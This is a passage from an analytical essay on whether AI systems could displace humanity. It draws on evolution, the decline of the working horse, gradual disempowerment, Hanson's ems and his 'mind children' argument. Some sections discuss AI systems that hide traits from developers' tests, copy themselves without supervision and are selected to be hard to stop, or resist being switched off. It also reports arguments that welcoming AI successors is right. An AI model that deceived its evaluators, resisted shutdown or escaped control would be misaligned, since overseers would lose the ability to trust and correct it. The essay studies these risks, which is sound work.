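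Developers can act as breeders in the calculation above. Suppose they test the agents in every round and delete a fraction *d* of the corner-cutters before copying the rest. The ratio of corner-cutters to other agents is then multiplied by 1.2 × (1 − *d*) each round, so it shrinks if *d* is more than one-sixth. Deleting one corner-cutter in five each round would make the trait slowly die out. Developers can therefore counteract natural selection here if their tests are good enough and they act on the results.

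Hendrycks doubts that they would. A company that rejects a profitable but untrustworthy system may lose customers to a company that accepts it. He thinks this pressure leaves developers so little choice that the distinction between artificial and natural selection isn't useful. Also, removing a system may be impractical once an economy depends on it. In the calculation, *d* could be high at one company and zero at its competitor.

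An intelligent system might also realise what the tests are for and hide the trait. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that for the explanation to be Darwinian, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and responding. This is a good objection to Hendrycks's explanation, but they acknowledge that deceptive AI might cause a catastrophe without natural selection.

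Training is one possible source. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent as the most obvious selection pressure on today's leading systems. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its score on a training objective. If a model can raise its score by misleading whoever does the scoring, training can teach it to mislead, even without competition between generations. Developers' and users' choices about which systems to keep could become a more important pressure later.

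Domestication would not make AI safe for everyone. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. Those systems could remain under their owners' control and still be a disaster for other people. This would resemble the colonisation of Australia more than a conflict between humans and machines, since one group of people would be using a new technology against another.

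Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI would be dangerous. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time, selection would favour the ones that were hardest to stop. Even then, their evolution need not be blind, because intelligent systems might plan their own changes. Human control could also weaken without any system escaping. If developers let AI systems design, test and approve their successors, people could remain formally in charge while making few of the decisions.

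In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. That is a good reason to take inexpensive precautions now, but it isn't evidence of how likely the threat is.

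Some writers expect AI systems to seek power even without natural selection. Self-preservation and resources help with almost any goal, so a system might pursue them as a means to its own. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that this argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, whereas natural selection is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. But he hasn't shown that the assumptions are wrong. A system that can plan well enough to fetch coffee can presumably work out that it couldn't do so if it were switched off. How much it would do to avoid being switched off depends on its other goals and on what its developers have trained it not to do.

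### Institutions that no longer need people

AI could also displace people even if no AI system seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people to take part. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed, since a government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers can't let all of them starve.

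In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to earn money, and their customers can buy it because they have earned money too. If AI systems did most of the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers. People would then have less to spend, so businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

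Competition would push firms to replace people with AI. A firm that insisted on human approval for each decision would be slower than one that left decisions to AI. A firm could also copy an AI system as soon as it needed another, while training a person takes years. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, few of which apply to AI. As people came to expect automation, they would spend less on learning skills that AI might soon make worthless, which would make them easier to replace.

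Governments might not step in, because a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough, because every system could obey its owner while people as a whole lost influence.

They describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous through investments or government payments but control a shrinking share of the economy, which is marginalisation in the sense used here. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get what they need because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, if a household spent a tenth of its fixed income on energy and demand from AI raised the price tenfold, the same amount of energy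 would take its whole income. AI would then be competing with people much as farmers competed with foragers for land, even though nobody had attacked the household.

This cause fits the history better than the others proposed for AI. British industry needed the food that farmers grew and the labour of their children, and the farming population fared well. Colonists in Australia wanted land for sheep but had much less need for the people living on it, who lost nearly everything. Hanson describes the same mechanism when he remarks that the fast-growing part of the world stops needing the slow part.

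But being unnecessary has not always been so dangerous. Rich countries support many millions of pensioners who will never work again. This is limited evidence, because pensioners vote and have relatives who work, while a fully automated economy would have no workers to speak up for people without jobs. Oil states are a closer test, since their governments can raise much of their revenue without taxing most citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has stayed democratic through half a century of production. Institutions can evidently outlast some of the conditions that made them responsive, at least when they are strong beforehand, although Norway still needs workers.

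Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on AI replacing people at nearly everything. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and most displaced workers or their children found other work. The decline of the working horse shows what can happen when a machine takes over almost all of a worker's tasks at once.

### The end of the working horse

In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief warned about the future of human workers by comparing them to horses. His warning seemed to come true in 1982, when US unemployment passed 10%, but the rate has mostly been well below that since. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that his comparison is still useful because horses, too, had survived many earlier predictions of their decline.

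From about 1750, England's new canals let a horse pull fifty times as much cargo as it could in a cart. Transport became cheaper, and people moved so many more goods that horses stayed in work, although some observers had expected the canals to replace them. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still needed horses to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

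The internal combustion engine was different because it replaced horses at nearly every job, though this took decades. Early tractors could plough, but they could not work between rows of growing crops as the 1924 Farmall could. As late as 1940, most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. The country's horse population was 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960.

Some economists think comparative advantage will protect human workers from this fate. The essay explains why it did not protect horses. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. A farmer with three acres to plough should therefore have the horse plough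 one, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

The horse's work is therefore worth what 10 ton-miles of hauling earns, which is $2 a day at 20 cents a ton-mile. If its upkeep costs $3 a day, the farmer saves a dollar a day by getting rid of it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing. The theory shows which work a horse should do if somebody keeps it, but it doesn't show that the work will cover the horse's upkeep.

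Cheaper goods did not save horses either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to feed, but horses also needed stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time, and these costs may have fallen much less. In the comments, the author admits that this weakens the comparison, since AI might make nearly everything people need cheaper. Wages could then fall far and still buy enough to live on.

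The author therefore sketches a model in which investors choose between equipment for human workers and fully automated production. It can take this form:

*Y* = *AK*₁^α *L*^(1−α) + *BK*₂

The first part is what *L* workers produce with equipment *K*₁, and the second is what automated capital *K*₂ produces without them. *A* and *B* measure how productive each method is, and α, which economists usually put at about a third, measures how much human work depends on equipment. Investors divide their money so that an extra unit of capital earns the same either way:

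α*A*(*L*/*K*₁)^(1−α) = *B*

When *B* rises faster than *A*, investors buy less equipment for workers and more automation. The wage is proportional to (*A*/*B*^α)^(1/(1−α)), so it falls unless *A* grows at least α times as fast as *B*. If automation improves by 10% a year, technology that helps workers has to improve by about 3.3% a year to keep wages from falling. If it improves by only 1.5%, wages fall by nearly 3% a year and halve in about 25 years. The model doesn't predict these growth rates, but it shows that human workers' wages could fall even if the workers became more productive every year.

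People differ from horses in ways that matter more than wages. A horse's owner decided whether to feed and breed it. Much of the decline came from owners not replacing their horses, rather than from mass slaughter. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000, or 6%. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and those with savings can live for a while without working. In the model, automation also raises the return on capital, so people who own enough of it could grow richer as their wages fall.

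Voters can tax that capital and share the proceeds among people who own none, which horses could not do. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the question of whether votes would remain effective. Retraining is a weaker protection. Horses moved from coach routes to station deliveries, but engines could eventually do that work too. Most of the jobs still open to horses, such as racing and pony rides, require an actual horse. There may be many more jobs that require an actual person, but it's hard to see how they could employ everyone.

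### Whether competitors could hold back

Hendrycks relies on Sutton's first step, as do Kulveit and colleagues, because if companies and countries could agree to keep people in charge, those that did so would not lose out to those that didn't. Hendrycks accepts that enough coordination could stop natural selection from shaping AI, but says it would have to be unprecedented. Acting alone can be dangerous. When Russia's rulers kept out industry, the country fell behind its rivals and then lost a war to them.

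But an agreement needs only the consent of those able to build the most advanced systems, not a world government or even a common view of how to run the world. Governments with very different aims agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They have also kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, although they have not eliminated the weapons.

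AI would be harder to control than ozone-damaging chemicals or nuclear weapons. Industry found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might lose a large economic and military advantage. A trained system is also much easier to copy and hide than a uranium enrichment plant. However, training the most advanced systems takes large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which governments can monitor.

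Sutton's claim that AI succession is "inevitable" depends on there being no deadline. Suppose an agreement has a 5% chance of breaking down each year. It has about an even chance of lasting 14 years but only an 8% chance of lasting 50, and it will almost certainly fail eventually. If the yearly risk is 1%, its chance of lasting 50 years is 61%. Whether AI succession happens in the lifetime of anyone alive today could therefore depend less on the lack of a world government than on how well a few governments and companies keep their promises.

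## Whether the pattern reaches the people who build the successor

The people who built farming and industry, or their children, became the new population, and the people displaced were outsiders. No earlier population lost its place to something it had made itself. Humans are making AI, so the fate of those outsiders seems to be the wrong precedent for predicting what will happen to humans.

The objection rests on very few cases, but there is also a reason to expect builders to do well. They can shape a new way of life around their own needs while it is still small. Early farmers sowed the wheat that was easiest to gather, and mill owners bought machines that their workers could run. By the time farming and industry were strong enough to displace anyone, they already suited the people who started them. Developers likewise train AI systems to be useful to people, while people still control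 the money, the laws and the electricity supply.

The reply is that farming and industry were things people did, and nothing those people made, whether crops or power looms, could have taken their place. Their survival is therefore weak evidence about people who make something that could. They could live the new way of life themselves, their children carried it on, and they owned or commanded the land, animals and machines it needed. These connections protected them, and AI could remove all three.

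In the past, people who lacked one link could often rely on another. A fifty-year-old handloom weaver could not easily start again in a mill and didn't own one, but his children could find work there. Most British workers owned very little and came through industrialisation because industry needed their labour. If AI ends the need for labour, people like them will have to rely on descent or ownership. Whether AI systems could count as anyone's descendants is disputed, so the case for the builders depends mainly on whether people could take part in the new way of life or own it.

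### Joining by brain scan

Hanson's ems come closest to letting people live the new way themselves, since each em is a copy of a person. But he expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand people, and in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he lowered this to "the best few hundred humans". An employer who can copy the best engineer as often as needed has little reason to pay for a copy of the second best. A farming village could not copy its best workers, so it needed ordinary ones too, and a forager of average ability could become a farmer.

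Even the few people chosen for scanning would join the em economy in an odd sense. If the scan leaves the original person alive, the em starts work while the human has to retire like everyone else. Hanson sets aside the philosophical question of whether the em is the same person, which didn't arise for foragers who took up farming.

Other people might still become ems if they could afford it. Hanson told MIT IDE that parents should consider teaching their children to be "willing and ready to emigrate to this new civilization". In his scenario the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so modest savings might support a slow one for a long time. Such an em would live in the new civilization without a job and depend on its property as much as any human retiree, so most people would still need to own property after being scanned.

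Caplan doubts that much of human life would carry over even among the ems with jobs. In his review for Econlib, he asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have always varied a lot in how hard they work and how readily they submit. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and they were still recognisably human. This is a fair answer about personality, but it doesn't address the billions of people whom nobody would copy.

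### Augmentation

With conventional AI, people would have to join by using it to improve their own abilities. Hanson told MIT IDE that when machines are very different from people, each is more likely to do many jobs better than the other. Ems are so similar to humans that an em who is better at some jobs will probably be better at nearly all of them. Conventional AI is a less exact substitute, so for a while it may leave more room for people to work with it.

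Such a partnership could end as it did in chess. For some years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, strong players working with programs could beat programs playing alone. Today's best programs gain little, if anything, from human help. A person with an AI assistant is competitive only as long as the person's contribution outweighs the delays and mistakes they introduce. Surgery on the brain or some closer connection to computers might keep the pair competitive for longer, but whatever part of the system remained human would still have to help more than it hindered.

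### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

In a September 2025 opinion piece in *PNAS*, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that humans and AI could unite much more closely, forming a single evolutionary individual. This is a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole, such as the human body. The body's cells descend from single-celled organisms that once reproduced alone, but they now mostly live or die with the body.

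According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of a union between humans and AI. AI systems already influence whom people meet and which careers are open to them. People train AI, which then changes how people behave, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a future in which humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the centre for information.

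In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that humans and AI could become one individual only if children inherited the interactions with AI that affect how well their parents survive and reproduce. Dependence alone would not be enough. He imagines a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and loads each child's device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. If some combinations of person and device led to more children than others, natural selection would act on the combinations. People and their devices would gradually come to depend on each other, until no law was necessary to keep them together.

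Rainey uses an experiment with bacteria to show how an outside rule could start this process. Researchers grew a red strain and a green strain together in 60 small wells. They discarded 30 of the communities every 48 hours and started two new ones with samples from each of the other 30. When they picked the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mix, both strains were still there. The bacteria had no inclination to cooperate, but the researchers' rule made each strain's survival depend on the other's.

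The 35 rounds took 70 days, but 35 human generations, at 29 years each, would take about a thousand years. AI systems change greatly within a few years. Companies also tend to replace a model for all its users at once, so a child would inherit little that was specific to its parents' AI. A government could change that with a law like the one Rainey imagines, but selection would still have to wait for people to grow up and have children. A union of this kind seems unlikely to form in time to decide who dominates an AI economy.

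Rainey and Hochberg also describe a union that would not pass from parent to child. In the opening of their piece, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in the blog post *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they picture an AI spread through the world's institutions, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". Rainey (2026) accepts in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that such a system would fall largely outside the full definition of an evolutionary individual. It would affect which people did well but would not reproduce together with them.

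In the same paper, Rainey suggests that companies might combine with AI. Ordinary companies compete but don't have offspring that resemble them. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were all in an AI system, its owners could copy the system into a new company and hire new people to work with it. Competition would then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and they would probably keep the employees who best followed the AI's instructions. Selection among companies could happen much faster than selection among families. But it would be a poor way for people to join the successor, since they would have a place only while companies needed human staff.

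Complex cells arose when two kinds of microbe merged, but Rainey notes that the two did not end up as equals. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. He warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, and that having created AI "would confer no protection". But Hochberg says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology release that such a change would be neither anomalous nor "necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more stable forms of organisation.

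Mitochondria have flourished, as nearly every animal and plant cell contains them. But most people who hope to keep a place in an AI economy want to go on making decisions, which they could not do in a union where they only supplied energy and children. They might not even share in the union's experience. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without being a cognitive one.

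A population can also be harmed by something that arose within it. The facial tumours that kill Tasmanian devils began as a devil's cells and now spread from animal to animal as a separate lineage. Rainey uses such cancers to show that a product of one lineage can become an independent competitor. The devils did not design their tumours, so they are only a partial precedent for people who build their successor, but the case does show that evolution does not guarantee a population protection from what it produces.

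### Humans as owners

Even if most people could not live the new way themselves, they might still own the economy built on it. Hanson expects humans to retire in comfort because they own everything from which the em economy would arise, including land, shares, bonds and patents. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, his reply to a reviewer, he pictures humans and ems sharing financial, legal and political institutions, as retirees and workers do today. Ems would have reason not to rob humans, because they would need those institutions too.

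Caplan agreed with much of this after a conversation with Hanson, but thought it sounded far better in plain English. In *What the Future Holds*, he explains that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, because each could do the other's work. Humans would still live well because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots would have only their wages. He summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that people could keep getting richer as their numbers grew, whereas Thomas Malthus thought population growth would hold incomes down.

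This forecast concerns humans as a group. Hanson told MIT IDE that humans would be collectively rich, but that people should make sure everyone has assets or insurance to cover their needs. Someone with neither would have no wages or investments to live on, even though the economy would be richer than any before it.

Hanson's forecast also covers a very short time. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he says that humans could own most of the em world "for a while", and that he can say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last a year or two. He had called a comfortable retirement "a reasonable hope", which he says is quite different from telling people not to worry. After they debated the subject in October 2016, Caplan wrote on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most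 30%.

In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger Guive argues that humans could keep their property even if they were weak and useless. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war if the Alaskans resisted. Guive thinks the main reason they don't is that people would no longer feel their own property was safe, so they would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to take humans' property, because each of them might lose its own next. Guive therefore recommends giving AIs property rights.

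The argument works only if taking from humans would alarm other AIs. It would fail if a single AI became powerful enough to ignore everyone else, or if AIs could coordinate so well that they didn't need human institutions. It would also fail if AIs could agree that only AIs have rights. This last possibility seems the most serious weakness, because colonists drew a similar line for a long time. In Australia and on the American plains, settlers took enormous amounts of land from Indigenous peoples while feeling fairly secure in their own titles. Alaskans are safer partly because any line that excluded them could as easily exclude people in Montana.

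Guive discusses some of these conquests and calls Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the conquerors' interests. From this history, Guive guesses that AIs would be more likely to expropriate humans if a separate and very powerful AI society met human society suddenly, and less likely if many different AIs gradually joined organisations that also included people. This is close to the distinction between outsiders and builders. It suggests that the builders' advantage comes from having the successor develop under their laws, and that they could lose it if AI developed very quickly or mostly out of their sight.

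Property rights for AIs would also let them accumulate wealth. Suppose that humans own 99% of all capital and AIs own 1%, that everyone earns the same return, and that the AIs reinvest all of it. If humans spend a tenth of their returns, their wealth doubles nine times while the AIs' wealth doubles ten times. The AIs would then own as much as humans after about 66 doublings of their wealth, which would take five and a half years if it doubled every month and more than a thousand years if it doubled every twenty years. If humans spend half their returns, the AIs would catch up after only 13 doublings. Humans would be far richer than today in either case, so the gradual dilution of their share threatens their control more than their comfort.

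### Owners in name only

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that people who nominally owned the machine economy would keep control of it. In an interview recorded in August 2025, Rob Wiblin raised the objection that if humans own all the AIs, the profits will flow to humans. Duvenaud replied by pointing to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on a huge new source of wealth. As he understood it, they even became a little poorer in absolute terms.

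The aristocrats did better than that, since real land rents kept rising until late in the nineteenth century. They do fit his argument in that they lost their importance without anyone seizing their estates. His other example, the monarchy, is better. English kings once had enormous power, and their successors still have palaces and a title but very little power. Someone can evidently remain the formal owner long after other people have begun to make the decisions.

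Duvenaud thinks people might live well for a long time before this became dangerous. Goods and services would get cheaper, and nobody would have much reason to take anything from people until the machine economy had doubled enough times to make land or energy scarce. He imagines a family living contentedly on an acre, using energy that could run perhaps millions of virtual beings. A government or culture shaped largely by machines might consider those beings more deserving and the family "criminally decadent". The government could then legally tax or regulate the family off its land.

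He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting a small rent forever. Keeping them alive would cost such an economy very little, and property rights might hold. But he argues that humans would be extremely vulnerable if those rights failed. That seems right even if AI systems never steal anything, because taxes and planning laws already determine how much a title to land is worth.

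*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways to give everyone a share of the income from AI and ranks them by how much control people would also get. Under a universal basic income, people receive cash and can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund lets the state act as a shareholder too. With universal basic capital, citizens own shares themselves and can vote them. Citizens would have the most control if each owned some of the machinery itself, with a switch to shut it down.

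Trammell and Ho use the switch to show how people without jobs could have leverage like that of striking workers, though they acknowledge that it could be very dangerous if done badly. Strikes give workers leverage because employers lose money when work stops. If machines did all the work, a switch would let people without jobs impose a similar loss. New machines would need switches too. If the switches covered only the machines in use at the start, they would cover about 3% of the stock after it had doubled five times. People who ran the machines would also have a strong incentive to get round the switches.

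Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to assume that people need such leverage, since every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work it does not value highly. They compare this to paying tax, where each rich citizen helps pay for a legal system that punishes other rich citizens who cheat. Such an arrangement could in principle support people without jobs indefinitely, but it depends on everyone expecting it to continue, so it is less secure than holding something the economy can't do without.

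### Who the builders are

So far in this report, "humans" has meant everyone, but a few companies are building the most advanced AI. Most people have no say in what those companies make, and many live in countries that have no such company. They will encounter AI much as farmers outside Britain encountered British cloth, as something other people made.

However, English farmers in 1700 count as builders because industry grew up around them and gave their children work. Very few of them had anything to do with the inventions that followed, so inventing something was not what made people safe. If AI makes people's labour unnecessary, living near the company that built it will not protect them much. A programmer in San Francisco and a farmer in Malawi could both find that they have nothing to sell, although the programmer is much more likely to own shares and to live under a government that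 can tax AI companies.

The owners and managers of those companies have the best claim to be the builders, and even they would be linked to the successor mainly through ownership. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that can replace labour will entrench those who already have power and give society less reason to care about everyone else. Most people have little capital. A commenter under the post *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* noted that 7% of American income tax returns include rental income, and that most of the people filing them could not live on the rent alone. Many more people own shares or a pension, but few own enough to live without wages for the rest of their lives.

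A reader of Caplan's review on Econlib argued that this concentration would be harmless. If the owners of ems refused to trade with other people, those people would be no worse off than if the owners lived in another solar system. If the owners did trade, both sides would gain, and if they gave things away, nobody could complain. The reasoning would hold if the owners did live in another solar system, but on Earth they would use the same land and energy as everyone else. Aboriginal Australians lost their country because Britain took their land, not because it refused to trade with them.

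So the builders' precedent may apply to only a small part of humanity. Hanson expects the gains from the em transition to be shared less equally than those from recent transitions. The gains from industry spread widely, mainly because a growing economy needed more workers and customers. In an AI economy, gains would have to spread through shareholding, taxation or generosity, and governments would have to arrange much of this.

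### What foresight adds

The people who first planted wild wheat could not have known that their descendants would give up foraging. AI developers know that they may be building a successor, and some say so. They can also choose many of its properties, and Caplan's optimism depends on their building the right kind of mind. He argues in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that humans will remain in charge of business and politics as long as AIs are psychologically robot-like. If AIs are like humans instead, he expects them to develop an identity of their own and probably do terrible things to the rich minority of people who no longer contribute anything.

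Hanson doubts that the builders would have such a free choice. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he reports Caplan's argument that humans will at first control which brains they copy and the copies' circumstances. Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and found no good reason to think that all the copies, or "ems", would be slaves, let alone so docile that they lacked human personalities. In his earlier reply to Caplan, he pointed out that threats of pain seem to motivate people only in routine physical work, and that employers who want creativity and initiative use other methods. If the same is true of AI, the most obedient systems may not be the most useful, and companies under competitive pressure would be tempted to give up some obedience.

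Developers also can't be sure of getting the properties they choose. They can test how a trained system behaves, but they can't read its goals directly. Guive compares neural networks to brains and calls them opaque even to themselves. An early farmer who saved seed from the wrong plant got a worse crop the next year, but a developer who misjudges an AI system might discover the mistake only after copies of it have taken over a lot of important work.

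People might also find it hard to notice when they were losing control. Rainey warns that a component which starts out as a tool can become part of a larger system without anyone recognising the change, because it still looks like a tool. A company might let an AI system draft its plans, then approve them with fewer and fewer corrections, without anyone ever deciding to hand over control. Its directors might foresee the general danger and still not know when to stop.

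Still, people can prepare for a general danger. Hanson told MIT IDE that the em revolution could happen within about five years once it began, so people should arrange their assets and insurance beforehand instead of waiting for clear signs. Duvenaud wants better forecasting, better government and better ways to coordinate while people still have the power to create them. It will be easier to have pension funds buy shares in AI companies, or to pass a law giving citizens a claim on those companies' profits, while voters' work is still valuable. Foragers had no comparable opportunity to prepare as farms advanced.

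Foresight helps only people who can act on it. Britain's landowners could see industry growing and controlled Parliament, so they could make their concessions slowly. Most people today can see AI improving but have little influence over it except as voters and customers. Those who do have influence may use it for their own benefit. Rainey ended his 2023 paper by worrying that someone could engineer a union of humans and AI for malevolent purposes.

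The objection fails if it means that makers are safe from what they make. Earlier builders were safe because they could do the new work and owned much of what it required, and most people may be unable to do either in an AI economy. But the objection succeeds against comparing humanity directly to the Neanderthals or the foragers of Europe. Humans start out with all the property, write the laws under which AI develops, and can influence what kind of successor it becomes. The displaced outsiders had none of these advantages. Anyone who argues that AI will replace humanity as farmers replaced foragers has to explain how humans would lose them, and can't draw that explanation from the history of foragers, who never had them.

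## Whether AI systems would be our descendants, and whether that would justify replacement

The foragers who invented farming did well as a population because the farmers who replaced them were their own descendants. Hanson thinks AI systems will literally be our descendants too, and that people who resist them are like parents who fight a child for being strange. If he is right, humanity could lose its dominance as the argument forecasts but have much less reason to mind.

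### Hanson's case for mind children

Hanson took up Moravec's phrase "mind children" in August 2023 for an essay, Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, which argues as follows:

1. A gene is any part of a person that codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants, whether or not it is made of DNA.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been cultural.
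3. Developers are giving AI systems human culture, including friendship, music, law and liberty, because they want these systems to fit in among people. AI systems will pass these things on to the systems they help to build.
4. AI systems will therefore carry our genes, which makes them our descendants.
5. Natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, however strange. Fighting them for their strangeness would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

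Hanson compares AI with the settlement of space. Someone might want to keep everyone on Earth because space is so large that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might even kill those who stayed behind. Hanson replies that taking sides makes sense once both populations exist, but nobody lives in space yet, and people alive now would be the ancestors of both. He says AI systems will likewise be our descendants, spreading out through the range of possible minds.

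Hanson allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. With AI, that exception could cover almost everyone who has or wants children, because a human child could go to space but couldn't become a machine. The claim that the rivals don't exist yet is also doubtful. When Hanson wrote, he thought AI was at least decades away from doing most people's jobs, but a child born that year could still be working when such AI arrived and would then compete with it.

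### Which line of descent

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, argues that in calling AI systems our descendants, Hanson confuses genes with memes, the pieces of culture that people copy from one another. A person carries several lines of inheritance, each with its own generations, and one can flourish while another dies out. AI systems may inherit our memes, but they inherit none of our DNA. On this account, people who fear for their children are not making an evolutionary mistake, because one of their lines of descent is under threat from another.

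Hanson answers this kind of complaint in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* by saying that he means "descendants" literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing causes to resemble it and that tends to produce more things like itself. Descent through DNA is a special case. By this definition, a pebble that knocks other pebbles in the same direction has descendants, though they soon stop rolling, and so does a novelist whose book influences other novelists.

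He is entitled to the definition, and he isn't confused about it. But it makes the last step of his argument harder to defend. Biologists use a simple condition, known as Hamilton's rule, for when natural selection favours helping a relative:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related, which is ½ for a parent and child. A person and an AI system share no DNA, so *r* is 0, and selection on DNA never favours a sacrifice for the AI, however much it gains. For culture, *r* could be well above 0, and *b* could be very large because AI systems are easy to copy. Selection on culture could therefore favour a sacrifice that selection on DNA works against. The instincts Hanson appeals to, such as a parent's devotion to a baby, evolved through DNA in animals that had little or no culture.

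Even if we trace descent through culture, most people would be very distant ancestors of AI systems. A language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people, so each of them contributes a tiny share, and someone who has published nothing contributes almost nothing directly. Hanson has blogged for decades, so he has a better claim than most to be an ancestor. We can also infer little about what happened to a people from the survival of their culture.

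Adoption counts in Hanson's favour, because adoptive parents love children who share their home and culture but not their DNA. A commenter on his post plausibly answered that people rarely care about descendants merely as descendants, and are attached to particular human beings and to humanity in general. An adoptive parent loves a particular child and would hardly be consoled to hear that a more successful heir had replaced the child.

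Hanson writes that the descendants most worth indulging are those who inherit most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and seem most likely to spread widely. An AI system that displaced human children would do badly on the third criterion, however well it did on the others. Even someone who accepts his whole argument therefore has good reason to find out how AI would treat people before helping it to spread.

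### What natural selection favours

It's also unclear why an evolutionary mistake should worry anyone. Contraception is a mistake in the same sense, and many people use it without regret. Hanson might accept the comparison, since he regards low birth rates as a sign that modern culture has gone wrong. But people who agree with him about birth rates usually want more people, or their own way of life to continue. Neither wish is a reason to welcome whatever reproduces best. If Hendrycks is right that competition will favour deceptive AI systems, their success would not make them any more deserving.

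Evolution can explain why parents love their children, but it doesn't follow that they ought to extend that love to everything that meets the technical definition of a descendant. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*, a forum post that reprints an earlier statement of Hanson's view, objects that we could also call a computer virus our child, but would not treat it as one. Hanson agrees that a self-copying virus is a descendant, but thinks it is a poor one. Calling AI systems our descendants therefore tells us very little about whether they should replace us. That depends on whether they would resemble children in the ways that make people willing to hand the world over to their children.

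### How much AI would inherit

Hanson expects developers to shape AI systems to think and act roughly as humans do, so that they fit into jobs and institutions made for humans. He also expects laws and social pressure to keep them peaceful, as they do people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that Hanson too quickly assumes that AI trained to fit into the human economy will have values like ours. A system rewarded in training for good writing can learn to write movingly about friendship without valuing friends. Carlsmith also doubts that legal penalties would restrain AI systems that held most of the military and economic power.

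Sutton also welcomes AI as humanity's offspring, but the AI he hopes to build would inherit much less from us. In a lecture at MIT, he described his goal as an agent's mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" (The Tech, 2026). In the abstract of his UCLA talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) predicts that learning from experience will replace learning from human data. If he is right, today's language models may be the most human-like AI we get. His agents could still pick up culture by living among people, as a child does, but they might learn how people behave without coming to want the same things.

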